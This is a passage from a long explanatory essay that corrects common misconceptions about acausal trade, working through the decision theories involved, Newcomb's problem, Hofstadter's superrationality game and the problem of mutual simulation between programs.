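# Common misconceptions about acausal trade

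## What do proponents mean by acausal trade?

Acausal trade is a "speculative form of cooperation" (EA Forum, *Acausal trade*) between agents who can neither affect each other nor communicate. Each does something the other values because it infers that the other will do the same, either by predicting the other's behaviour or from the similarity of their reasoning. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, in isolation, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) reports that some decision theorists think a player who faces a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because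 that makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Acausal trade applies this reasoning to an exchange of favours.

### The parts of the definition

According to the reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum, two agents trade acausally when each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it. Neither agent can influence the other, perhaps because neither knows where the other is, or because they are too far apart for a signal ever to travel between them. They therefore can't send each other offers or hold back their side of the trade until the other delivers.

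An agent can benefit another agent that it cannot affect, because agents can care about things they will never see. People care about suffering in distant countries, and some wish that long-dead strangers had suffered less. Suppose B wants there to be less suffering anywhere, and A relieves some of it where A lives. A has then given B something that B values, although B never hears of it and nothing changes where B is. In the textbook games, the benefit instead comes through an organiser, who collects both players' answers and pays them both.

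The two agents also want different things. In a toy example from LessWrong, one agent values time most and the other values space most. Either may end up in a place rich in the resource the other prefers. In a place with plenty of space and little time, the agent that values time can do almost nothing for its own goal but a great deal for the other's. If each agent works toward the other's goal whenever it ends up in the wrong place, both can expect to get more than if each had pursued only its own.

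Both parties must also gain relative to the no-interaction baseline, which is what each would get if neither took the other into account. An agent that ends up below its baseline has made a gift or a mistake rather than a trade. The weaker party must therefore be able to do something the stronger one values.

Neither agent observes the other's choice, so each acts on what it can infer about that choice. In some versions, an agent must even estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists. Most of the philosophical difficulty concerns this inference. A's own choice may be evidence about B's, but whether that gives A a reason to choose one way rather than another depends on one's theory of rational choice.

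### The decision theories in outline

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Anything the act cannot influence counts as fixed, even if the act provides evidence about it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An EDT agent considers how likely each outcome is given that it performs the act, whether or not the act would cause that outcome.

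Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are related views that evaluate the output of an agent's decision procedure, or the agent's whole policy, wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT as a replacement for both older theories. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises FDT as choosing how you would like all instances of your decision function to behave. UDT is called "updateless" because the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the particulars of its situation.

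Rejecting UDT is not enough to reject acausal trade, although the LessWrong entry presents acausal trade as a special case of UDT. Oesterheld holds that cooperation through correlated choices works in most non-causal decision theories. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) lists EDT, FDT and even some variants of CDT as theories that recommend cooperating with an exact copy of oneself.

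### The two-agent example

In a hypothetical case, two isolated agents, A and B, can each help the other by giving up 1 unit of its own value to create 3 units of the other's.

| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A +2, B +2 | A −1, B +3 |
| **A refuses** | A +3, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

The baseline is the bottom right cell, where both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, whatever B does, A is 1 unit better off refusing, yet both prefer mutual help to mutual refusal.

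Now let q be the probability that B helps given that A helps, and r the probability that B helps given that A refuses. Under EDT, helping is worth 3q − 1 to A and refusing is worth 3r. A should therefore help when

3(q − r) > 1,

that is, when q exceeds r by more than a third. With q = 0.7 and r = 0.2, helping is worth 1.1 and refusing 0.6, a gain of 0.5 for the helper. B's situation mirrors A's, so if B's estimates are similar B reaches the same verdict.

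The probabilities q and r affect an EDT agent's decision only through the difference between them. If q = 0.95 and r = 0.9, A's expected payoff is 0.85 lower if it helps, so A refuses even though B will almost certainly help. If q = 0.4 and r = 0, A helps even though B will probably refuse. A wants B's help and considers only how much more of it to expect if A helps, so gratitude and fairness play no part in either decision.

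A CDT agent calculates this differently. It uses the same probability p that B helps for both options, because nothing A does can alter B's choice. Helping is then worth 3p − 1 and refusing is worth 3p. Refusing is better by 1 whatever the value of p, so the agent always refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how such an agent reasons when it faces a perfect psychological twin: "My action will not affect that of my twin."

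The CDT agent can agree that q is 0.7 and r is 0.2, and even that its helping would be welcome news about B, but it denies that welcome news is a reason to act. The disagreement between CDT and EDT is about which probabilities belong in the calculation, and no further facts about B would settle it.

A CDT agent will arrange to cooperate only with copies of itself that have not yet been made. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns in the morning that a trustworthy being will copy her overnight and have the copies play against her the next day. If she can commit today to cooperating, she should, because the commitment will cause tomorrow's copies to cooperate. She will still refuse to cooperate with a partner whose reasoning does not derive from her future self.

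FDT gives the same verdict as EDT in this example, but by different reasoning. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure returned "help", counting every place where that output makes a difference. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes two players whose decisions are 80% correlated, meaning that when one cooperates, the other does so with probability 0.8. If refusals match at the same rate, then q = 0.8, r = 0.2 and helping comes out ahead by 0.8. An FDT agent refuses when paired with a CDT agent, because the CDT agent refuses regardless. The weak point in this reasoning is the meaning of "follow", since B's policy is not a physical effect of A's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* acknowledges that the argument would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

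Information can also close the gap between q and r. In a variant of the dilemma that Oesterheld describes, twenty people answer a letter by post. Anyone who writes "C" raises everyone else's payoff by $2, and anyone who writes "D" raises their own by $5. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. With nineteen partners instead of one, EDT recommends cooperating if 38(q − r) exceeds 5, which requires a gap of only about 0.13. Then a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predicting these games tells you that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so q and r become nearly equal and EDT recommends defecting. It would do so even if he had told you that everyone else was cooperating. An updateless agent would still cooperate, because the policy that looked best before the postal worker spoke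 was to cooperate whatever he said.

### Two ways the choices can be linked

So far we have taken q and r as given. Proponents give two reasons why B's choice would be related to A's, even though neither can affect the other.

Acausal trade can rely on correlated reasoning. If two agents, A and B, face similar problems and think about them in similar ways, A's conclusion is evidence about B's. The agents need not be exact copies. Oesterheld starts with copies and then adds small differences: one player has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the same letter in a different typeface. These differences don't affect the reasoning, so the correlation stays strong. It weakens as the differences start to affect how the players think. How far it extends to agents quite unlike oneself is disputed.

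The other answer is prediction. B predicts A's policy and makes its own help depend on that prediction, for instance by helping if and only if it expects A to help. B must predict A well but need not think like A. Suppose B predicts A's choice correctly with probability *a*, whichever choice A makes. Then q = *a* and r = 1 − *a*, and the condition 3(q − r) > 1 becomes *a* > 2/3. If B is right 90% of the time, A's expected gain from helping is 1.4. A may doubt that B follows such a policy, however. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B does, and that B will otherwise refuse whatever A does, the expected gain falls to 0.2. At 40%, A no longer expects to gain by helping.

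In that calculation, A has an evidential reason to help only because B's policy is conditional. If B helped no matter what, q and r would both be 1. In a symmetrical trade, A's policy also depends on B, which could create an endless loop in which each agent predicts the other's prediction. Whether the agents need full simulations of each other to escape this loop is a separate question.

Usage of the term is not settled. Oesterheld says that people usually use "acausal trade" to mean the prediction route, and he calls cooperation based on similarity "superrationality". But he also suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' knowledge supplies the correlation directly, so they don't need to model each other. The broader usage has the advantage of grouping two routes that share a threshold, since A needs q to exceed r by a third whether the difference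 comes from similarity or prediction.

### From superrationality to partners with other values

The correlated-reasoning route goes back to the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. His *Metamagical Themas* (1985) reprints a June 1983 *Scientific American* column in which he put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends. Each friend sent him one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each person would therefore collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

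Hofstadter argues that if reasoning alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for every rational player, just as two schoolchildren in different counties get the same answer when they divide 507 by 13. So the players will all send the same letter. Each gets $57 if they all cooperate and $19 if they all defect, so a rational player cooperates. This is superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should choose as if they will all reach the same answer. Hofstadter adds that each player must not only be rational but also count on the others to be rational, to count on everyone else to be rational, and so on.

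His friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, had come very close to the argument. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then treated that number as fixed and defected because that was his best reply to it. He had used his own inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but he didn't use his final choice in the same way. A causal decision theorist would say that he did everything correctly.

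The experiment provides little evidence about whether the argument is sound, because the argument concerned ideal reasoners and Hofstadter's friends plainly did not reason that way. But it is evidence against assuming that clever people are automatically superrational with one another. Oesterheld prefers to base the case on similar decision methods rather than shared rationality, because he thinks this makes the argument more rigorous and more widely applicable.

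Gary Drescher took the idea further in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He argues that it can make sense to act for the sake of an outcome that one's action does not cause, as long as that outcome would occur if one acted that way. He then drops the assumption that the same two people exchange favours. With a third agent, C, in the example, A can help B and C can help A, but B can do nothing for A. If A's decision about B resembles C's decision about A, then A's helping B is evidence that C helps A. The earlier condition still applies, but q and r are now the probabilities that C helps. Drescher offered intuitions rather than a formal theory, and his argument assumed perfectly rational participants who know each other to be perfectly rational. As far as he knew, it was an open question whether the decisions of people of ordinary rationality are linked closely enough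 for the argument to work.

In Hofstadter's game, every player wants money for themselves. The last step is to extend the reasoning to partners who want different kinds of things. Oesterheld asks the reader to imagine caring only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering is left. You can either reduce it slightly more, for a gain of 1, or do something worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about art, science or happy societies. An art lover somewhere else may be in the opposite position, with a world full of interesting things and a great deal of misery that she could easily relieve. If she reasons about such choices as you do, your decision to serve her values is evidence that she serves yours. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the most developed proposal of this kind, applies this reasoning to agents scattered across a very large universe.

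You and the art lover follow roughly the same rule, which is to serve the other's values when you give up little by doing so and they gain a lot. Because your starting points differ, the rule leads her to relieve suffering and you to foster art.

### Why "identical reasoners" is the wrong definition

Popular explanations of acausal trade tend to begin with twins, and some discuss nothing else. CodeSOTA's *Acausal Trade*, an online explainer, presents the core insight as the idea that perfect reasoners in identical situations reach identical conclusions, and that this can substitute for a causal connection. Its leading example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect clone. This is a fine introduction to correlated choice, one of the two routes to acausal trade, but it has several problems as a definition.

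The main problem with using copies as the example is that it removes the exchange. Suppose A and B are copies who both want there to be more forest, no matter where. Giving up 1 unit of one's own value to create 3 units of the other's then just means getting three forests for one. A would do that without considering B, and so would a CDT agent, so there is no dilemma and nothing to trade. The dilemma returns only if each copy cares about its own payoff and not the other's, which is an unstated assumption in the explainer's game. Both copies then gain from mutual cooperation, but neither has to work out what the other wants, and each could describe what the other supplies by examining itself.

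Treutlein's model of ECL lets us quantify this. It sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, and assumes they care about what happens everywhere. A compromise benefits an agent when agents of other types adopt it, and harms the agent when those of its own type do. Put the numbers of the two-agent example into a large population with two types, where each agent has probability *p* of being of the other type. If everyone helps the other side, you gain 3 units from each agent of the other type and lose 1 from each agent of your own. The compromise is a net gain for you when 3*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above a quarter. At *p* = 0, everyone is of one type and only the losses remain, so Treutlein concludes that no trade is possible. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), an introduction to ECL, presents a model in which almost all of the benefit of cooperating likewise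 comes through agents whose values differ from one's own, though the balance between cooperating and defecting is sensitive to the parameters.

Identical conclusions are not sufficient for cooperation either. Two CDT agents with the same mind, in the same situation, will both conclude that they should refuse, so they fit the explainer's formula but gain nothing. Identical conclusions are also not necessary. In the two-agent example, a q of 0.7 and an r of 0.2 were enough, and on the prediction route B can be a stranger with a completely different design, as long as it predicts A well. CodeSOTA does mention programs that inspect each other's source code, in a closing list of applications, but its definition doesn't cover them.

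The corrected definition doesn't require the agents to be as similar as the popular one does, but it requires their goals to differ more. Five other misreadings are common: that acausal trade needs causes that run backward in time, that the agents must simulate each other, that it presupposes a multiverse, that it is the same as blackmail, and that the parties literally negotiate.

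## Does acausal trade need causes that run backward in time?

Proponents of acausal trade do not claim that an act today can change what happened yesterday. Popular accounts often give the impression that it can, usually while retelling Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, describes the predictor in a related puzzle as "someone with a time machine, or a supercomputer, say". A sceptical RationalWiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, describes the AI as "reaching back" into its past, and in CodeSOTA's *Roko's Basilisk* the AI "reaches back through time". After Dinner Conversation, a magazine of philosophical fiction, summarises a story whose narrator argues that the AI "will have mastered time travel" and will go back to punish the unhelpful. The Programmable Mutter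 newsletter essay *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* groups the basilisk with stories in which some future "rearranges the past" to bring itself about.

Of these accounts, only the short story depends on time travel. The RationalWiki article also states that the AI and its victim "need have no causal interaction", and CodeSOTA adds that the AI is supposed to influence the past "without violating causality". Both include the correction alongside the metaphor, but the metaphor is easier to remember. The Conversation makes a more instructive mistake by treating the time machine and the supercomputer as interchangeable. It is describing Newcomb's problem, which a time machine would turn into a different, much easier problem.

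### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. On Monday, a predictor studies you and forecasts what you will do on Wednesday. On Tuesday, it fills two boxes. It always puts $1,000 in the transparent box. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. On Wednesday, without knowing the forecast, you either take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Nobody changes what is in the boxes after Tuesday.

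Let *a* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice you make. For an EDT agent, the two options are worth:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000*a*
- two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000

An EDT agent prefers one-boxing when 1,000,000(2*a* − 1) > 1,000, which means that the predictor's accuracy, *a*, must exceed 0.5005, hardly better than a coin flip. At 80% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

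The threshold is low because the prize is a thousand times what you give up to get it. In the two-agent example, the benefit is only three times what each agent gives up, so the threshold was two-thirds.

A good track record does not guarantee that *a* is high in the required sense, because the forecast also has to vary with the chooser. If 90% of people one-box, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right 90% of the time. But it fills the opaque box for everybody, so your choice provides no evidence about the contents. An EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes.

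### Where the arrows point

The forecast can differ from one chooser to another even though the choice doesn't influence it. On Monday, you already have certain habits of thought and find certain arguments persuasive. These lead to the forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. They also lead, through your deliberation, to your choice on Wednesday. Your choice and the box's contents then determine your payout. Every cause in this sequence comes before its effect.

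A falling barometer is evidence of a storm for a similar reason. Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. Likewise, if a stranger bumped your arm on Wednesday and you grabbed both boxes by accident, the million would still be in the opaque box, and the forecast would have been wrong.

*Functional Decision Theory* adds the output of your decision procedure to the diagram as a separate item, with one arrow to the forecast and another to your choice. The forecast and the choice can then match although neither causes the other, like the answers of Hofstadter's two schoolchildren. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this kind of link "subjunctive dependence". Neither arrow runs backward in time, because the procedure's output, like a fact of arithmetic, has no date. Much of the technical dispute about FDT concerns whether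 such arrows make sense at all.

If the predictor had a time machine, Newcomb's problem would stop being controversial. If the predictor travelled to Wednesday, watched you choose and returned to fill the boxes, taking both boxes would cause the million to be missing. CDT would then recommend one-boxing, as EDT and FDT do. The same would happen if a hidden trapdoor removed the money whenever you reached for the second box. Backward causation would therefore make acausal reasoning unnecessary. The decision theories disagree only when your choice is linked to the contents of the boxes without causing them.

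Some philosophers connect prediction with backward causation. William Lane Craig has suggested that if a predictor were perfect, we could say that the choice caused the prediction. But his suggestion requires an infallible predictor, and the calculation above works with one that is 80% or even 51% accurate. Nozick stipulated only that the predictions were almost certainly correct.

The time-travel reading correctly describes how an EDT agent behaves in the standard puzzle, where the agent acts just as it would if its choice determined what the predictor did on Tuesday. But treating a choice as evidence about the past and treating it as a cause of the past can lead to different actions once the agent learns more. An EDT agent that looked into the opaque box and saw the million would take both boxes, because its choice would no longer be evidence about anything it cared about.

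### A partner who acts a century later

The same structure applies to a trade between agents who live at different times. Suppose two expeditions leave the same port under the same charter, and after that no signal from either ever reaches the other. A, on the first expedition, must choose this year whether to help, and B, on the second, must make the same choice a hundred years from now. The gains and losses are the same as in the two-agent example.

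A studies the charter, which has shaped how people on B's expedition think, and predicts from it whether B will help. A helps only if it expects B will. The charter is in both agents' past, and it influences A's prediction and B's eventual choice. B's choice does not influence anything A does.

By B's turn, A has already helped or refused, so B is in the same position as the person facing the boxes. A's help, worth 3 to B if it happened, corresponds to the million. The 1 unit that B can save by refusing corresponds to the visible $1,000. If A predicts with 90% accuracy, an EDT agent in B's position expects 1.4 more from helping than from refusing, as before. A CDT agent refuses, because nothing B does can change a decision A made a century ago.

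A's side of the trade needs a link too. A gains from its conditional policy only if B's choice depends on that policy, perhaps because B can infer it from the charter. Without that link, A would do better to keep its unit and hope that B helps anyway.

Suppose instead that B learns from a message, before it chooses, that A helped. If B helps because it read the message, A's act has caused B's, and the exchange is ordinary reciprocity running forward in time. But if B is a pure EDT agent, the message removes its reason to help, as the postal worker's tip did in Oesterheld's letter game. An A that foresaw the message would predict B's refusal and refuse too. An updateless B would still help. So a trade across time can fail because the later party already knows what the earlier one did, a problem that would not arise if B's choice could change A's earlier one.

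If two agents are so far apart that light cannot travel from either one's choice to the other's, neither choice is in the other's past. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which choice came first, so "backward" has no settled meaning for these choices.

### Wording that invites the mistake

Some of the confusion comes from proponents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, writes that you can "control" things you have no causal interaction with, "including events in the past". His main example is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the two copies far apart and give them the same inputs. Each copy can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. So the copies must make the same choice. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's, which Carlsmith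 calls a kind of magic.

Carlsmith then extends the example to the past. Suppose the copying happened on Monday and you choose on Friday. Monday's state, together with the program that runs from it, already determines which button you will press. When you deliberate and press one on Friday, you settle what Monday's state was always going to produce. Carlsmith says this does not change Monday's state. You cannot change the past the way you can replace the milk in your fridge with juice. In a deterministic world, he adds, you cannot change the future in that sense either, yet people still find it natural to say that they control it.

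Here "control" means a relation between a decision and the facts that go with it, which stretches the ordinary word. We usually test whether someone controls a thing by changing what they do and seeing whether the thing responds. If a technician seized one copy's arm and made it write something else, the other copy's whiteboard would stay the same. The copies' movements normally match because their reasoning reaches the same outcome.

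In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that knowledge of physics should be enough to assure us that we can't influence the past. Carlsmith replied that everyone agrees about the physics and that the dispute is about which facts an agent should hold fixed while deciding, though he conceded that he might have put things less provocatively. Another response, *notes on can you control the past*, attributes much of Carlsmith's sense of oddness to a faulty framing.

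The LessWrong entry on acausal trade has a similar problem. It says that UDT takes into account an agent's own algorithm "as cause and caused", meaning that UDT treats the agent's internal make-up as something with an explanation of its own, while CDT treats it as given. A hasty reader could take the phrase to describe a loop in which an act helps to produce the agent who performs it. The entry also lists "the logical requirement of optimality" among the influences on an algorithm. A requirement of logic is not a cause in the sense that a push or a signal is, but the entry describes both in the same terms.

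### The case for taking both boxes

Even without backward causation, acausal trade assumes that an agent can have reason to act because of a link that its act does not cause. Many philosophers reject this claim, and surveys of philosophers find somewhat more two-boxers than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

Their main argument is that taking both boxes dominates, meaning that it is better in every possible state of the world. The opaque box is either full or empty. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so you do not need to know which state you are in. Carlsmith sharpens the point with an example from Drescher. Imagine that a friend can see into the opaque box and wants you to be as rich as possible. Whatever your friend sees, they will advise you to take both.

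The standard reply is that one-boxers end up richer. Take a predictor with 99% accuracy and a thousand people of each kind.

| | 1,000 one-boxers | 1,000 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque box full** | 990 get $1,000,000 | 10 get $1,001,000 |
| **Opaque box empty** | 10 get nothing | 990 get $1,000 |
| **Average** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers and one-boxers can both accept every number in this table. Two-boxers compare people within a row, where taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, while one-boxers compare the figures in the table's bottom line.

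The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known defence of two-boxers against the charge that their choice leaves them poorer. He argued that they did not turn down a million dollars, since the money was already out of their reach when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. On this view, the average winnings measure how well the predictor treats each group and are no evidence of which choice is wise. Carlsmith illustrates this with a being who pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. You might have good reason to acquire that belief, but it would still be false.

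Lewis allows that it can be rational to become a one-boxer while there is still time. Anything you do before Monday's study can influence the forecast, so even a CDT agent would commit itself in advance if it could. The philosopher Simon Burgess advises people to commit to one-boxing before the predictor has finished gathering information, and to take both boxes if they have missed that chance. Agents who want to trade acausally have usually missed it, because they never had an opportunity to influence their partner's beliefs.

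Schwarz, a philosopher who has criticised FDT, argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice in a version of the problem where both are transparent. You can see the million, and taking both boxes guarantees you $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. EDT also recommends taking both boxes here, because you can see what they contain, but FDT recommends taking only one. As Schwarz describes their position, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it, and by that standard one-boxing is better. He rejects the standard, so further cases in which one-boxers do well will not persuade him.

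Carlsmith's twin case is harder for Lewis's answer to handle, because nobody in it rewards irrational people. Suppose a CDT agent is initially 99% sure that its copy will take the thousand. It values sending the million at $10,000, because it sees a 1% chance of receiving a million, and it values taking the thousand at $11,000. But if it sends the million, its copy will too, and it will receive a million. Carlsmith objects that the agent is choosing on the basis of sums it should not expect to get. A causal decision theorist can reply that these values are meant to rank the options, not to forecast the payoff, and that the ranking is the same whatever probability the agent starts with. Lewis's answer also carries over, since an agent whose copy sends the million was lucky in its copy and would have been $1,000 richer if it alone had taken the thousand. Carlsmith does not accept that last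 comparison, because the agent and its copy cannot choose differently.

Acausal trade resembles the twin prisoner's dilemma more than Newcomb's problem in that the other party has a stake in the outcome. Newcomb's predictor has no stake and might be acting arbitrarily. A trading partner that helps only those it expects to help in return has an obvious motive, which is to avoid giving things away for nothing, so the objection that "it rewards irrationality" fits it poorly. This motive makes the conditional policy easier to explain, but it does not answer the dominance argument, which applies as soon as the partner's choice is fixed, whatever the motive.

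### What if the program had returned something else?

FDT also faces a difficulty in evaluating the possible outputs of an agent's algorithm. The agent has to compare what would happen if the algorithm returned "help" with what would happen if it returned "refuse", but a deterministic algorithm returns only one of these on a given input. If it returns "help", then "it returns refuse" is false in the same way that "507 divided by 13 is 40" is false. The agent therefore has to evaluate a logical counterfactual, a statement about what would follow from a mathematical impossibility.

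Classical logic can't tell an agent what would happen if its algorithm returned a different output, because everything follows from a contradiction. If the algorithm in fact returns "help", one can validly derive that if it returned "refuse", B would help, and also that B would refuse. An agent could then justify any choice by deriving a terrible consequence for the alternative. Causal counterfactuals avoid this problem because the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a procedure for evaluating them. You take a diagram of causes, set one variable by hand, cut the arrows that lead into it and let the effects spread forward. FDT does the same with a variable that stands for the algorithm's output. That works if there is a diagram showing what else in the world depends on that output, but there is no accepted method for drawing one. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this "perhaps the largest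 open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues that the problem has no solution. She starts with a mathematical theory strong enough to prove the true statements about what particular programs return, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the theory is consistent, it proves a program's real output, so adding the supposition that the program returns something else produces a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point describe the obstacle as "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor thinks it is both difficult and philosophical. She goes further and argues that counterfactuals about computations do not exist, so FDT, which requires them, is ill-defined. She limits this charge to the formula in the 2017 paper and exempts UDT and versions of EDT that handle logical uncertainty.

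Others have tried to supply the missing definition. *operationalizing fdt* works with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. An FDT traveller is supposed to ask what the driver would have predicted if the traveller's own procedure had returned "don't pay", and a definition has to give that "if" a meaning. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests that the range of impossible suppositions FDT needs may be narrow enough to treat formally, though it calls this speculative. In toy models built on the logic of provability, a deterministic agent has a well-defined set of possible outcomes to compare. These models show that the idea can work in small, artificial settings, but they do not provide a way to work out how much of a stranger's behaviour depends on the output of the agent's own algorithm,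 which an acausal trader would need to know.

Defenders of FDT also replied to earlier versions of the objection by arguing that CDT relies on fictions too. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, states CDT as the advice to do whatever would most likely bring about good outcomes "were you to do it", which is a counterfactual. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an act you did not perform could have happened only if the laws had been broken or the universe had started differently. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* reports that many philosophers expect trouble for CDT whichever of these one accepts. It describes Gallow's attempt to avoid both, but does not find it convincing.

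In the parable *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), by transhumanist_atom_understander, a customer sues a delivery robot for taking an hour to make a delivery that should have taken fifteen minutes. The robot claims that the shorter route would have taken six hours. The customer's evidence is a simulation of the pizza's flight. The robot objects that a complete simulation of the station would include the robot's own programming, and so could never show the robot launching along the other route. The judge accepts the flight simulation because it is what robots use to plan. A complete simulation would be useless for planning, since it would only show the robot starting another simulation.

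So deterministic agents can evaluate options they will never take, as long as they use a model that leaves out the process of choosing. This counts against the idea that every supposition about an untaken option is meaningless. But the flight model has only one launch velocity to vary, and everyone agrees what depends on it. An FDT agent must also decide what else to vary along with its own choice. That certainly includes its copy's choice, and perhaps the forecast of a predictor who used a rough psychological model, or the choice of a stranger who reasons somewhat alike. FDT does not yet have a rule for drawing this boundary that is as clear as CDT's. The comparison with CDT therefore weakens jessicata's strongest conclusion, but leaves the practical problem of deciding what to vary.

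EDT needs only the probabilities q and r, not logical counterfactuals. An agent that is still deliberating can assign some probability to each conclusion it might reach, even though only one is mathematically possible. Logical induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, has so far yielded evidential conditionals like these, but not the kind FDT requires. Oesterheld and Treutlein's case for cooperation can rest on such probabilities, so it doesn't depend on FDT being well-defined.

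EDT has trouble, however, with a case that fits the same diagram as Newcomb's problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer without causing it, and EDT seems to recommend giving up smoking, though this would protect nobody. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, counts this as a case where FDT does better, since the lesion does not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker can notice her own craving. Lighting a cigarette then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke.

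That reply also limits which trades EDT can support. Suppose A and B tend to choose alike only because both inherited a generous temperament. A can notice its temperament before it chooses, and its choice then gives it little further evidence about B. The gap between q and r remains only if A's final decision is still evidence about B after A has accounted for its own inclinations.

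## Do the agents have to simulate each other?

Acausal trade does not require simulation. The belief that it does comes from a story common in science fiction and informal explanations. In the story, civilisation A runs a detailed simulation of a distant civilisation, B. The simulated B runs its own simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on. The two reach an agreement through these nested simulations. A makes the beautiful paperclips that B values, and B gives some animals the happy lives that A values.

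Simulating an agent means running a copy of its decision-making step by step to see what it decides, and this is only one way to predict what someone will do. You can often predict what a friend will order in a restaurant without simulating them. Some acausal trades do depend on B predicting A, but the story leaves out every method of prediction except simulation, which takes the most computation.

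Simulation also appears in some accounts as something one agent gives the other in a trade, which adds to the confusion. If B wants more copies of itself to exist, A can do B a favour by running one, but A still needs some way to work out whether B will do anything in return.

### Why naive mutual simulation never ends

Suppose A and B are computer programs that can read each other's code. Each runs the other with its own code as the input, and helps if and only if the other helps. To decide, A starts a copy of B. That copy has to decide about A, so it starts a copy of A, which starts another copy of B, and so on. The chain never ends, so neither program reaches a decision, however fast the computer is. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for an alternative to simulation because of this infinite regress.

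The regress arises only when each agent's choice depends on simulating the other. If B always helps, A's simulation of B ends at once. Newcomb's predictor can simulate the person choosing between the boxes, as long as that person isn't simulating the predictor.

Stopping the chain at a fixed depth doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A₀ always helps, A₁ simulates its partner playing against A₀ and copies the partner's move, A₂ does the same with A₁, and so on. Somebody who expects to face A₁ can write a program that helps A₀ and refuses A₁. In A₁'s simulation the program helps, so A₁ helps in the real game and loses 1 unit while the program gains 3. Every fixed depth has this weakness, because the partner can be written to treat the full program differently from the shallower version in the simulation.

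The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, rejects the idea that the agents have to simulate each other. He agrees that A and B could have something to offer each other without any causal contact. But he argues that writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other would take far less computation than simulation, because nested arguments can avoid the endless recursion of nested simulations. A proof can refer to B's conclusion without reproducing every step B takes to reach it.

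### Proving that the other will help

Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's code. Its earliest solution to the prisoner's dilemma was a program now known as CliqueBot, which helps if the other program's code is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. CliqueBot only compares the text of the two programs, so it doesn't need to simulate the other one. In the two-agent example, two CliqueBots help each other and get 2 units each. Neither player could do better by switching to a different program, because CliqueBot would refuse to help and the player who switched would get at most 0.

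CliqueBot is fragile, however, because a single extra space in one copy makes both copies defect. Oesterheld gives another example in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs have the same logic, but they defect against each other because their text differs.

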